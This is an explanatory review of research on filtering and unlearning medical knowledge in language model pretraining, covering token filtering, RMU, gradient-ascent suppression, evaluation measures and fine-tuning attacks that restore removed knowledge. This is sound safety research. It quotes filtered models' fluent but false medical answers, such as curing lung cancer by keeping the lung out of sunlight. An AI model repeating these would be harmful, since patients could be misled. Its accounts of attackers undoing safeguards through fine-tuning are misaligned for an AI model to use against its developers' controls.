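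The measure of filtering's effectiveness was the compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss. Even a small increase in the labeling error rate made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, though further errors made little difference once the labels were poor. This suggests that a roughly accurate classifier won't be enough, which is one reason to use methods designed to tolerate missing labels, such as the one Shilov and colleagues propose.

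Random flips also spread errors evenly over the corpus, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss a particular topic repeatedly. A model trained on the filtered corpus might then learn that topic well and the rest of medicine badly. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the quality of their classifier, and they name missed subdomains as an open question for their method.

### Compensating with a looser threshold

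A developer who cannot improve a classifier can still lower its threshold, so that it misses less medical text but flags more of everything else. Suppose a corpus contains 100 medical tokens and 900 others, and a loose filter removes 99 of the medical tokens and 400 (44%) of the others. If the model and the corpus are large enough, the model can learn most of the other subjects from what remains.

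Rathi and Radford tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters at a range of thresholds. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters moved them closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. At any given size, however, these filters made the models perform worse in all areas. The researchers say the approach suits a developer with unlimited computation, and conclude that in this setting even a bad classifier can make an effective filter. For a developer with limited computation, a loose threshold removes medical knowledge more thoroughly but reduces general ability.

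### Learning from rough labels

The Gemma features worked for medicine because the autoencoder happened to have hundreds of medical ones, but it might have too few for a more obscure subject. Rathi and Radford therefore tried a simpler method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole sentences or documents and every token took the label of the sentence or document that contained it. With document labels, every "the" in a medical article counts as medical, as does any digression on a nonmedical topic.

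Token classifiers trained on these rough labels were only slightly worse at matching the finer ones. Language models trained on the filtered corpora were also only slightly worse, although the gap grew with model size. This is plausibly because many of the labelling errors cancel out. "The" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so its labels give the classifier no consistent signal, while "catheter" appears almost entirely in medical ones. The classifier can then score individual tokens sensibly even though nobody labelled them one by one.

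The last experiment tested labels from a weak annotator. In the main study, the models that supplied the labels were far more capable than the ones the researchers trained, but a company building the most capable model has no better model to supply labels. To imitate that situation, Rathi and Radford built weak classifiers on a pair of 13-million-parameter models and trained them on up to half of the labelled data. These classifiers then labelled the other half, and the researchers used only those labels, mistakes included, to train a stronger classifier built on the 224-million-parameter pair.

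The strong token classifier became more accurate than the weak classifier that labelled its training data, but the strong document classifier was consistently less accurate than its weak counterpart. The number of examples may be part of the reason. Half of the data comes to about 4 million labelled tokens but only about 64,000 labelled documents, so a document classifier has much less chance to average out errors in the weak labels. Whatever the cause, a developer with only weak labels has more reason to trust a token classifier than a document classifier.

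## How medical knowledge is removed

Once a classifier has labelled the corpus, researchers can filter out the medical text, use it to train the model against medicine, or do both.

### One sentence under three filters

Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Volunteers at the flooded school had to insert the catheter by torchlight". Suppose also that each word is one token, and that the token classifier labels "insert the catheter" as medical and the other nine words as non-medical.

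Document filtering keeps or removes the sentence along with the page it appears on. If the page is from a nursing manual, the developer drops it, and the model trains on none of the sentence's twelve words. If the page is a news report about a flood, the classifier will probably label it non-medical, and the model trains on the whole sentence. Training then makes "catheter" more probable after "insert the", just as it would with an unfiltered corpus.

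Token filtering keeps the sentence, whichever page it appears on, but stops the model from learning to predict the three medical words. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In loss masking, the model reads the full sentence, but the developer ignores the losses on the medical words when adjusting the weights. In removal, the developer also replaces each medical word with the same placeholder, shown here as [blank].

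| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict | What it can still pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, nursing manual | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, not even "by torchlight" |
| Document filtering, flood report | The full sentence | All twelve words | That a catheter is something people insert |
| Loss masking | The full sentence | The nine non-medical words | What kind of text follows a mention of a catheter |
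| Removal | "Volunteers at the flooded school had to [blank] [blank] [blank] by torchlight" | The nine non-medical words | That three medical tokens stood here |

### Coherent context or complete removal

Rathi and Radford point out that loss masking leaves an indirect way for the model to learn about medicine. When the model predicts "by" and "torchlight", it uses its activations for all the earlier words, including "catheter". If a more informative representation of "catheter" would improve those two predictions, training adjusts the weights to produce one. Over many pages, the model could build a fairly good representation of "catheter" without ever being trained to predict the word.

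Removal prevents this, because the word never enters the model. But the model has to predict the remaining words from a text with holes in it. Three blanks do little harm to the flood report, but a typical page that the document classifier flags as medical would lose about half its words. The model probably learns less ordinary English from such a page than from an intact one. Cutting the words out and closing the gaps would be worse, since the model would learn from phrases like "had to by torchlight".

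Loss masking keeps the context coherent for the text that the model should learn, but the model can still learn indirectly from the masked text. Removal prevents this but makes the context less coherent. In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, medical knowledge was harder to restore after removal than after loss masking, which suggests that the indirect learning is large enough to matter.

### RMU: disrupting a finished model

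RMU leaves pretraining alone. Li and colleagues take a finished model and make two copies, one that they freeze and one that they fine-tune. They choose one layer and look at its activations on two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. They also draw a random list of numbers, **u**, scale it to length 1 and keep it fixed throughout. Fine-tuning then minimises this loss:

loss = average over forget tokens of ‖a(t) − c**u**‖² + α × average over retain tokens of ‖a(t) − a₀(t)‖²

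Here a(t) is the fine-tuned copy's activations on token t, and a₀(t) is the frozen copy's. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in two lists. The number c sets the size of the random target, and α sets how heavily changes in the activations on the retain text count.

For example, Rathi and Radford used c = 20 and α = 100. Real activations are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two and **u** were (0.6, 0.8). The target would then be (12, 16). If the original activations for "catheter" are (1, 2), the first term starts at 11² + 14² = 317, and fine-tuning lowers it by moving the activations towards (12, 16). If the same adjustment shifts one activation for a retained word by 0.5, the second term adds 100 × 0.25 = 25. Fine-tuning therefore tends to produce adjustments that change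 the activations for medical text a lot while barely changing those for other text.

The target carries no information and is the same for every medical word, so the closer the activations get to it, the less they differ between "catheter" and "kidney". It is also much larger than normal activations, and experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have trouble processing such large inputs. To save memory, Li and colleagues adjust weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. The later layers are unchanged, which may help explain why fine-tuning reverses RMU so quickly.

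*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as very sensitive to keywords. According to the paper, once the model detects a hazardous concept, its activations are distorted for every later token in the prompt. If RMU behaves this way on medicine, the model would process the example sentence normally as far as "had to". After "catheter", it would do badly even on "by torchlight", which has nothing to do with medicine.

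The result depends heavily on the texts and settings. Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because a similar retain set could teach the model the same material again. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain set. Rathi and Radford used PubMed articles as the forget set and old books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. Old books contain little modern biology, so the second term of the loss gave the model's knowledge of biology little direct protection.

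The right value of c also varies, since some models have larger activations than others. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that adjusts c to the size of the original model's activations on the forget text. Glarou and Jaggi similarly set the target to five times the average size of the activations at the chosen layer, and searched for a suitable α at each model size. They gave RMU as many medical tokens as their own method used. They applied it to a model they had already trained on the filtered corpus, so their RMU results show what it adds to filtering.

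### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method reverses the ordinary training step. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way, which makes the actual next token more probable. This is gradient descent. Gradient ascent moves the weights along the gradient and makes the actual next token less probable. In their simplest form, the two steps are:

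ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × gradient on general text

suppression step: new weights = old weights + cη × gradient on medical text

The learning rate η sets the size of an ordinary step, and the multiplier c (unrelated to the c in RMU) sets how much larger a suppression step is.

Glarou and Jaggi take the ordinary steps on their corpus after removing the most medical 20%. After every 50 ordinary steps, they take one suppression step on documents from the most medical 5%, with c = 5, or c = 3 for their largest model. Each ordinary step covers 327,680 tokens, so at 20 tokens per parameter the largest model takes about 63,000 ordinary steps and 1,250 suppression steps. A suppression step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, so the method adds about 2% to the computation needed for pretraining.

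The flood report would probably stay in the filtered corpus, and ordinary steps would teach the model that "catheter" can follow "insert the". The nursing manual would probably be in the most medical 5%. When a suppression step uses its sentence "Insert the catheter slowly", the model becomes less likely to predict both "catheter" and "slowly", because the step covers every token in the document. The flood report never appears in a suppression step, so suppression can counteract what the model learns from it only if the effect spreads from manuals to other medical text. Glarou and Jaggi found that the effect does spread, as the model also became worse at predicting PubMed articles and the answers to medical exam questions.

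Gradient ascent is known to damage general ability when applied to a finished model. One reason is that the loss, −ln *p*, has no upper limit, so ascent can keep changing the model long after it has stopped making useful medical predictions. During pretraining, the 50 ordinary steps between suppression steps can repair some of the damage. Unlearning methods usually include a retain term for this purpose, like the second term in RMU. Glarou and Jaggi tried adding one in a small test with a different suppression objective. It more than tripled the compute needed for each suppression and made almost no difference to the result, so they left it out.

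Glarou and Jaggi also tested whether the filter is necessary. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression made medicine harder to relearn even when the model trained on the unfiltered corpus. Adding the filter gave a much better balance between this resistance and general loss. Without it, ordinary training steps keep teaching the medical knowledge that suppression steps counteract. They suspect that a larger model might have enough capacity to learn medicine despite the suppression.

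Suppressing only the medical tokens in each document, and not words like "slowly", did slightly less damage to knowledge of biology than suppressing whole documents, but it also made medicine somewhat easier to relearn. The difference may be small because most of the tokens in these documents are medical and some of the token labels are wrong.

### Separate records for the two kinds of step

The two formulas above leave out the optimizer, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. Most optimizers keep a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, which smooths out differences between batches. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, also keeps a running average of squared gradients and uses it to set a separate step size for each weight. These stored averages are the optimizer's state.

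Ordinary and suppression steps interfere with each other if they share one optimizer state. Suppose the running average gives the newest gradient a weight of 10% and earlier gradients 90%. The medical gradient would then determine only a tenth of a suppression step's direction, and the history of ordinary training would determine the rest. The medical gradient would also stay in the average and affect later ordinary steps. Glarou and Jaggi therefore keep two states, so that the two kinds of step interact only through the model's weights. The second state increases the memory needed for training by roughly a third to a half, depending on the optimizer.

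They compared the two arrangements with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimizer used for their main models. The table shows the changes in loss from the unfiltered baseline. They measured biology loss on bioRxiv abstracts.

| Optimizer and model size | State | General loss | Biology loss | Medical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon, 113 million | Separate | −0.02 | +0.57 | +0.47 |
| Muon, 113 million | Shared | −0.01 | +25.60 | +10.99 |
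| AdamW, 113 million | Separate | +0.07 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| AdamW, 113 million | Shared | +0.05 | +14.13 | +13.83 |
| AdamW, 224 million | Separate | +0.09 | +2.02 | +8.11 |
| AdamW, 224 million | Shared | +0.09 | +54.10 | +25.23 |

Sharing the optimizer state between the two kinds of step raised the medical loss much more than keeping it separate, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of a fine-tuning attack. Sharing also severely damaged the model's ability to predict biology papers. The loss on ordinary web pages barely changed, so a researcher who checked only that would have missed the damage. With AdamW, separating only the momentum was not enough. When the two kinds of step still shared the average of squared gradients, the 113-million-parameter model's general performance fell sharply.

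### Other ways to suppress

Gradient ascent makes the correct medical word less probable but doesn't specify what the model should predict instead. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six more specific objectives. The table describes what each would do with the word "catheter" when a medical document says "insert the catheter". A uniform guess gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

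| Objective | What the suppression step moves the model towards |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | An ever lower probability for "catheter" |
| Truncated gradient ascent | The same, but stopping once "catheter" is less probable than under a uniform guess |
| Maximum entropy | A uniform guess |
| Local entropy | Similar scores for the 5,000 tokens that the model currently ranks highest |
| Uniform-target self-distillation | The probability of a uniform guess for "catheter", with the other tokens keeping their relative probabilities |
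| Past-self distillation | The predictions that the same model made after 5% of pretraining |
| Small-model distillation | The predictions of a 61-million-parameter model trained on the filtered corpus |

Gradient ascent made medicine hardest to relearn for a given increase in general loss. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this is because suppression steps, which oppose medical predictions, complement ordinary training steps, which teach useful predictions everywhere else. More specific objectives add assumptions about what the model should predict, and these do not seem to help. The choice of target can also matter a lot within one objective. In past-self distillation, imitating the untrained model made medicine only 4% harder to relearn than filtering alone did, while imitating the model after 5% of pretraining made it 42% harder.

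This comparison is fairly weak evidence that gradient ascent is best in general. Glarou and Jaggi ran it on their smallest model and repeated only the most promising objectives at 224 million parameters, where gradient ascent still seemed to be ahead. They used the AdamW optimizer, whereas their main experiments used Muon. They also tried gradient ascent at four strengths but maximum entropy and local entropy at only one, so a better setting for either might have narrowed the gap.

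### When to start

Filtering is much less effective if a developer saves effort by applying it only to the later part of the corpus. Rathi and Radford tested this with models of up to 521 million parameters by starting loss masking at different points in pretraining. Starting 40% of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective, as measured by the compute slowdown. This makes sense because loss masking prevents further learning but doesn't remove the medicine that the model learned in the first 40%.

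The best starting point can differ for other interventions. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested measures that make a model behave more safely, such as rephrasing harmful text, starting them after 0%, 20% or 60% of the pretraining tokens. With standard text generation, starting after 20% to 60% often produced the most robust models.

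Glarou and Jaggi used the same three starting points for suppression. For later starts, they shortened the interval between suppression steps from 50 ordinary steps to 40 or 20, so that every model had the same number of them. They also adjusted the strength to keep general loss roughly equal. In the table, the relearning budget is a multiple of the budget for filtering alone at the same size, and the biology column gives the increase in loss on the answers to biology exam questions.

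| Model size | Start of suppression | Relearning budget | Biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0% | 3.05 | +1.01 |
| 113 million | 20% | 3.01 | +0.90 |
| 113 million | 60% | 3.67 | +1.18 |
| 224 million | 0% | 4.07 | +0.73 |
| 224 million | 20% | 6.11 | +0.72 |
| 224 million | 60% | 6.78 | +0.96 |
| 521 million | 0% | 13.53 | +0.70 |
| 521 million | 60% | 16.01 | +1.02 |

At every model size, starting at 60% made medicine hardest to relearn but also damaged biology the most. The shorter interval does not explain the extra resistance. When Glarou and Jaggi used the 20-step interval from the beginning in the smallest model, the relearning budget was only 2.77 times that of filtering alone.

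These results do not conflict with Rathi and Radford's. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on the filtered corpus from the start, regardless of when suppression began, so starting suppression late did not expose the models to more medical text.

Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start becomes more attractive as models grow. The biology results support this, since the advantage of starting at 0% rather than 60% rises from 0.17 to 0.23 to 0.32 across the three sizes. The relearning results show no steady trend. The early start kept 83% of the late start's budget at 113 million parameters, 60% at 224 million and 85% at 521 million. Each model also comes from a single pretraining run.

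Glarou and Jaggi's proposed explanation is that a model early in pretraining has not yet formed separate representations for medicine and other subjects, so gradient ascent on medical text disrupts features the model needs elsewhere. Larger models may form separate representations sooner, which would let suppression begin earlier with less damage. Glarou and Jaggi have not examined the representations to test this.

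Gradient ascent loses almost all of its benefit if it is applied only after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tested this on the finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same documents and replacing the ordinary training steps with a retain term. The relearning budget was only 1.06 times that of filtering alone.

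## Measuring what the model no longer knows

Researchers can test whether a model has lost medical knowledge by measuring how well it predicts medical text, how it scores on medical exams and how it answers health questions. These measures sometimes disagree, because a model can do badly on each of them for reasons other than not knowing medicine.

### Loss on medical articles

The simplest measure is the loss on PubMed articles that the model has not trained on. It needs no exam questions and works at every model size. Rathi and Radford also use it as a sanity check, since their filters are meant to prevent the model from predicting medical tokens.

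Glarou and Jaggi found that in models of about 1 billion parameters, document filtering raised the PubMed loss by only 0.21 above the unfiltered baseline. The increase was 4.05 when RMU was applied to the filtered model, and 8.04 with suppression during pretraining. Because loss is logarithmic, an increase of 0.21 makes the actual next token about 1.2 times less probable on average, and an increase of 8.04 makes it about 3,100 times less probable.

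A very high loss does not always mean that the knowledge was thoroughly removed. Rathi and Radford's models choose from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln 100,000, or about 11.5. RMU raised the medical loss to 10.73, which is almost as high. The model trained with token removal had a loss of only about a third of that. Yet a few steps of fine-tuning reversed most of RMU's increase, so much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

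*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss also ignores how the correct token ranks against the others. Suppose the probability of "catheter" falls from 0.40 to 0.04, but it remains the most probable token. The loss on that token rises from 0.92 to 3.22, yet a program that always picks the most probable token will write "catheter" in both cases. Yue and colleagues propose measuring how often the correct token is among the model's top predictions, which neither medical study does.

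Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that measuring loss gives loss masking an unfair advantage. The masked model is never trained to predict "catheter", so it will give the word a low probability in a PubMed article even if it has learned a lot about catheters indirectly. The high loss therefore doesn't show that it lacks knowledge of the subject. A similar doubt applies to suppression, because each suppression step directly increases the loss on medical text. For this reason, Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models exam questions and asked them to write answers of their own.

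### From loss to compute slowdown

The size of a filter's effect is hard to judge from loss alone, so Rathi and Radford estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text as the filtered one.

The conversion relies on a regularity in how models improve. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the finding by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 that loss falls as a power law when models and their training data grow. In a simple version, the loss of an unfiltered model trained with compute C is:

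baseline loss = A × C^(−α)

A and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of unfiltered models. Now suppose that a filtered model trained with compute C₁ has a medical loss of L₁. An unfiltered model trained with the same compute has a lower loss, L₀ = A × C₁^(−α). A smaller amount of compute, C₀, would give an unfiltered model the filtered model's loss, so L₁ = A × C₀^(−α). Dividing the second equation by the first cancels A and leaves L₁ ÷ L₀ = (C₁ ÷ C₀)^α. Therefore:

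compute slowdown = C₁ ÷ C₀ = (L₁ ÷ L₀)^(1/α)

For example, suppose α is 0.05, the unfiltered model has a medical loss of 2.50, and the filtered model has a loss of 3.90. The ratio of the losses is 1.56, so the slowdown is 1.56^20, or about 7,300. If α were 0.06, the same losses would give a slowdown of only about 1,650. The slowdown is this sensitive because the exponent, 1/α, is large. With α at 0.05, a 1% error in one of the losses changes the slowdown by about a fifth.

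Rathi and Radford report that, at 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gives a slowdown of over 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. (The formula in their appendix inverts the ratio, which would give 1/7,000.) They plotted the baselines' compute and loss on logarithmic scales and drew straight lines between the points, rather than fitting a single curve as in the example above.

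Slowdowns of 30 and 7,000 correspond to losses that are much closer together than the slowdowns themselves. If α were 0.05, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss about 19% above the baseline's, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss about 56% above it. Both measures are accurate, and slowdown is useful for comparing training compute, but it can make a model that predicts moderately worse look as if it had lost nearly all its ability.

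Shilov and colleagues, who removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model, use the same idea with different units. They report a "compute penalty" of 95% or 96% for document filtering, depending on how strict the filter was. If this means that the baseline needs only 5% or 4% of the compute to reach the same loss, the slowdown is a factor of 20 or 25, which is close to the figure for document filtering in medicine. They report 99% for their own method, which confines most of what the model learns about biology to particular weights and then deletes those weights. That would be a slowdown of about 100 times.

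*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a version that needs only one baseline, which avoids training a series of smaller ones. The researchers fit a power law to the baseline's loss at successive points in its training run, then use the fit to find how early in the run the baseline reached the other model's loss. But a large model stopped early in training may have a different loss from a small model that completed its training with the same compute, so the ratios from the two methods are not interchangeable.

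### Whether the baselines reach as far as 7,000

The smallest unfiltered model limits how large a slowdown researchers can measure directly. Rathi and Radford increased training tokens in proportion to parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. Their largest model, with about 1,816 million parameters, was about 30 times the size of their smallest and took about 890 times as much compute, so they could not directly measure a slowdown larger than that.

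A slowdown of 7,000 is well outside that range. It would match the filtered model with an unfiltered one of about 22 million parameters, roughly a third the size of the smallest baseline. The researchers apparently got the figure by extending the line past their last data point. Their list of architectures includes a 13-million-parameter model, which they used in an experiment on weak classifiers. An unfiltered baseline of that size would cover the gap, but they give 61 million as the smallest size in the pretraining experiments. The figure for document filtering doesn't have this problem, since a slowdown of 30 corresponds to a baseline of about 330 million parameters, which is between two of the sizes they trained.

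According to *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, the shape of a scaling curve and its constants may depend on the range of model sizes. A line that fits models above 61 million parameters may therefore be wrong at 22 million, and the large exponent would magnify the error. It is safer to conclude only that the filtered model predicts medical text worse than the smallest baseline does, which implies a slowdown of more than about 890-fold. Even that lower bound is about 30 times the slowdown from document filtering, so the ranking of the two methods does not depend on the extrapolation.

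### Why the slowdown grows with model size

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown increased with model size for both document and token filtering, and that token filtering was ahead at every size. The reason is that filtered models improve at medicine more slowly as compute increases. If their medical loss is B × C^(−β), with β smaller than α, the formula becomes:

compute slowdown = (B ÷ A)^(1/α) × C^((α − β)/α)

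For example, if α is 0.05 and β is 0.03, the exponent on C is 0.4. Ten times as much compute then multiplies the slowdown by 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

Larger filtered models still know more medicine than smaller ones, as long as β is above zero. Their medical loss falls with scale, but more slowly than the unfiltered baseline's. A developer who worries about what a model can do needs to know its absolute ability as well as the gap. If an unfiltered model could already do something dangerous with a ten-thousandth of the developer's compute, a 7,000-fold slowdown would not stop the filtered model from doing it too.

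The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few in its prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### Exam scores at the level of guessing

After training their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, Rathi and Radford tested them on MedMCQA, MedQA-USMLE and the medical subjects of MMLU. The unfiltered model scored substantially higher than the filtered ones, which all scored near chance (about 25%) on MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. Token filtering lowered scores on MedQA-USMLE and MMLU medicine more than document filtering did. The filtered models kept most of their ability in other subjects, so a general inability to answer multiple-choice questions does not explain their low medical scores.

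Exam scores are closer than loss to what a user might care about, and they don't unfairly favor masking, as loss does. But once a model is guessing, removing more knowledge cannot lower its score, so two filters with slowdowns of 30x and 7,000x can look much the same on an exam.

A score near chance is also weaker evidence that medical knowledge is gone when the model is weak. A weak model might have learned that warfarin prevents blood clots but be unable to follow a ten-line description of a patient. If a licensing exam asks which drug the patient needs, it will guess, as would a model that had never encountered warfarin. A strong model could follow the description, rule out some options and reason from whatever facts it had, so even a little remaining medical knowledge would probably raise its score. If it still scored 25%, that would be good evidence that the knowledge was gone. Models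 with 1.8 billion parameters are weak enough that they could plausibly score near chance because they can't follow the questions, even if they retain the knowledge.

An exam with too few questions can also miss small amounts of remaining knowledge. The version of MedQA-USMLE that Glarou and Jaggi used has 1,273 questions. A model that guessed on all of them would usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4%. A model that knew 25 of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 26.5% on average, so the two could not be reliably told apart by their scores.

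### Scoring a model that cannot take the exam

Cloze scoring can test a base model that has not learned an exam's format. The researcher shows the model only the question, calculates the loss on the text of each answer option, and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's choice.

The table shows invented losses for the question "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?", counting each answer as one token.

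| Possible answer | Unfiltered model | First filtered model | Second filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (correct) | 1.2 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Glucagon | 2.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Adrenaline | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Cortisol | 3.4 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

Under cloze scoring, the unfiltered model and the second filtered model get the question right because they give insulin the highest probability. The first filtered model gets it wrong because it gives adrenaline the highest probability. The second filtered model gives every answer a low probability but still ranks them correctly.

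Rathi and Radford used cloze scoring on their 1.8-billion-parameter base models and got results similar to those from the ordinary exams. The filtered models scored around chance on medicine, and token filtering removed more medical knowledge than document filtering. This makes it less likely that the low exam scores came from the extra training on multiple-choice questions.

Cloze scoring has its own distortions. A model may give "adrenaline" a high score whatever the question is, because the word is common in articles about sport. This bias matters more after filtering, when the model has less medical knowledge to outweigh it. Cloze scoring also presents each option separately, so the model cannot compare them or rule any out.

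### Task loss

Glarou and Jaggi present questions in the same way but use only the loss on the correct answer, averaged over its tokens. They call this task loss. In the invented example, task loss rises by 4.9 for the first filtered model and by 4.0 for the second, even though only the first gets the question wrong.

Medical task loss is the average of the mean losses on four medical test sets, weighted equally, so the 1,111 medical questions in MMLU count as much as the 16,407 in MedQuAD. To reduce random variation, the results are also averaged over four versions of each model saved during the last tenth of pretraining. The table shows how far each method raised medical task loss above the unfiltered baseline. RMU and suppression were each used in addition to document filtering.

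| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +3.54 | +3.94 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +3.61 | +4.19 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +5.10 | +4.79 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 | +4.69 | +4.09 |

At the largest model size, document filtering made each token of the correct answer about 4 times less probable on average. Token filtering made it about 21 times less probable, suppression about 60 times and RMU about 110 times. These results support Rathi and Radford's finding that token filtering removes more medical knowledge than document filtering.

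The increases in loss give less support to the idea that filtering becomes more effective with scale. The increase from document filtering is about the same at all four model sizes. The increase from token filtering grows, but part of the jump at the largest size may come from Glarou and Jaggi filtering 20% of tokens there, compared with 15% in the smaller models. The compute slowdown can still grow when the increase in loss is constant. If the baseline's loss falls from 4 to 3 while the filtered model's loss stays 1 higher, the ratio of the losses rises from 1.25 to 1.33, and the slowdown rises with it.

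Which method appears to work best depends on whether the measure is task loss or PubMed loss. At both 521 million and 1,030 million parameters, suppression raised PubMed loss far more than RMU did, but RMU raised task loss more. Suppression was much harder to undo, which neither measure could show before fine-tuning.

Improving a model's predictions of medical articles doesn't necessarily improve its answers. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the 521-million-parameter document-filtered model until its PubMed loss matched the unfiltered baseline's. Its medical task loss was still 1.54 above the baseline's, a slightly larger gap than before fine-tuning.

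Task loss depends heavily on wording. If the official answer is "myocardial infarction", a model that would write "heart attack" may get a high loss despite knowing the answer. Many MedQuAD answers are long passages, so the loss on them also depends on how well the model predicts ordinary words and the style of medical writing. Task loss measures the probability of the correct words, so, like PubMed loss, it is biased in favour of methods that directly reduce that probability.

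### Answers to health questions

Exams and losses don't show what a person would get from asking the model for help. To find out, Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on 460,000 chat examples and gave them questions from HealthSearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4 judged, yes or no, whether each answer was factually correct, whether it attempted to be relevant, and whether it was in fluent English.

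Token filtering reduced the quality of the answers much more than document filtering did, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the reduction. According to the main text, answers from models trained with token filtering were 4 times less coherent and relevant than the baseline's and 10 times less correct. The caption to the figure with the same results gives 3 times for coherence and relevance and up to 20 times for correctness. "Up to" might explain the higher figure for correctness, if the two versions of token filtering had different results, but it doesn't explain the lower figure for coherence and relevance.

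The judge assessed correctness in isolation, so a true statement could count as correct even if it did not answer the question. This could make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. For example, one of the published questions is whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected. The model trained with loss masking replied with general advice about diet and exercise for people with diabetes. Much of that advice is reasonable, but none of it is about treating the eyes.

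An answer counted as coherent if it read like normal English, even if it made no logical sense. The large drop in coherence therefore means the filtered models often failed to write normal sentences about medicine. For example, one answer about bone cysts ended by repeating "bacteria" over and over. The same models wrote about as well as the baseline on general instructions, so the problem was mostly confined to medicine. But the incoherence makes the correctness score harder to interpret, because a model that cannot write a coherent sentence will fail whether or not it has the relevant facts.

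### Whether a fluent falsehood counts as removal

Some of the answers are fluent but wrong. One gave peer pressure as the cause of botulism. Asked whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with token removal answered yes, then recommended regular lung cleaning and keeping the lung out of sunlight. The model trained with loss masking correctly listed smoking as a cause, but gave lung cancer as the most common cause of lung cancer. The document-filtered model listed real treatments (chemotherapy, radiation therapy and surgery), but also listed "lung cancer" three times as the types of lung cancer.

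A false answer is no more useful than a refusal to someone who wants to misuse a model, and it may waste their time. In that sense, a fluent but false answer counts as successful removal. But such an answer is worse than nonsense for a patient, because it reads like real advice. A developer who removed a subject would therefore also want the model to recognise questions about it and decline to answer.

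It is less clear whether a false answer shows that the knowledge is missing from the weights, because a damaged model could write something false even though its weights contain enough information to give the right answer after a little fine-tuning. The answers to another question are some evidence against this explanation for the filtered models. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three described a cold in terms of low temperatures. They seem to have used the everyday meaning of "cold", as one would expect if they had learned little about the illness. Rathi and Radford also observed that their filtered models repeated medical words from a question but almost always used them incorrectly. Still, five published answers from each model are too few to show how often each kind of error occurs.

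### Lost knowledge and lost capability

Medical knowledge consists of facts, such as that insulin lowers blood sugar. Medical capability is the ability to use those facts, for example to work out from a patient's symptoms what treatment they need. This capability usually requires knowledge, but also skills such as reading, reasoning and following instructions, which the model can learn from other subjects.

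A model can therefore lose the capability but keep much of the knowledge. RMU seems to have had this effect, since the models did very badly on medical text but recovered quickly when fine-tuned. A weak model may also have some medical knowledge without ever having had the capability. In both cases, exam scores and written answers measure only what the model can do now and can miss knowledge in its weights.

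Some text that a medical filter keeps can still improve a model's medical capability. For example, a puzzle book that mentions no diseases might help a model learn to rule out possible causes one at a time, which is useful in diagnosis. The filter would keep the book, and it should, because the same skill is useful in many other subjects.

A model can also lack medical knowledge but keep the skills needed to use it. If a user pastes a treatment guideline into the prompt, a model that reads and reasons well might apply it correctly without having been trained on medical texts. Rathi and Radford cite evidence from O'Brien and colleagues that document filtering does not withstand attacks that supply the missing information in the prompt. Tests that give the model only a question cannot detect this ability, so a thorough evaluation would also test the model with relevant medical texts in its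 prompt.

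## How easily the knowledge comes back

A model can do badly on every medical test because the knowledge is absent from its weights, or because the knowledge is suppressed, meaning that the weights still contain it but the model no longer uses it. The model's answers can look the same in both cases. The difference matters when an attacker has the weights, because the attacker has to teach the model anything it never learned but may need very little training to restore suppressed knowledge.

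### Testing for absence

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them. They fine-tune a model on some of the facts targeted for removal, then ask about other targeted facts that can't be inferred from the first set. In medicine, a researcher might reteach the model that warfarin prevents blood clots, then ask which vitamin prevents scurvy. The first fact gives no clue to the second, so if the model can now answer, the second fact was probably in its weights all along. For facts that models had learned in pretraining, this kind of fine-tuning recovered 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, similarly reports that methods based on gradient ascent often suppress knowledge without erasing it, and that the knowledge can return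 after fine-tuning on harmless text.

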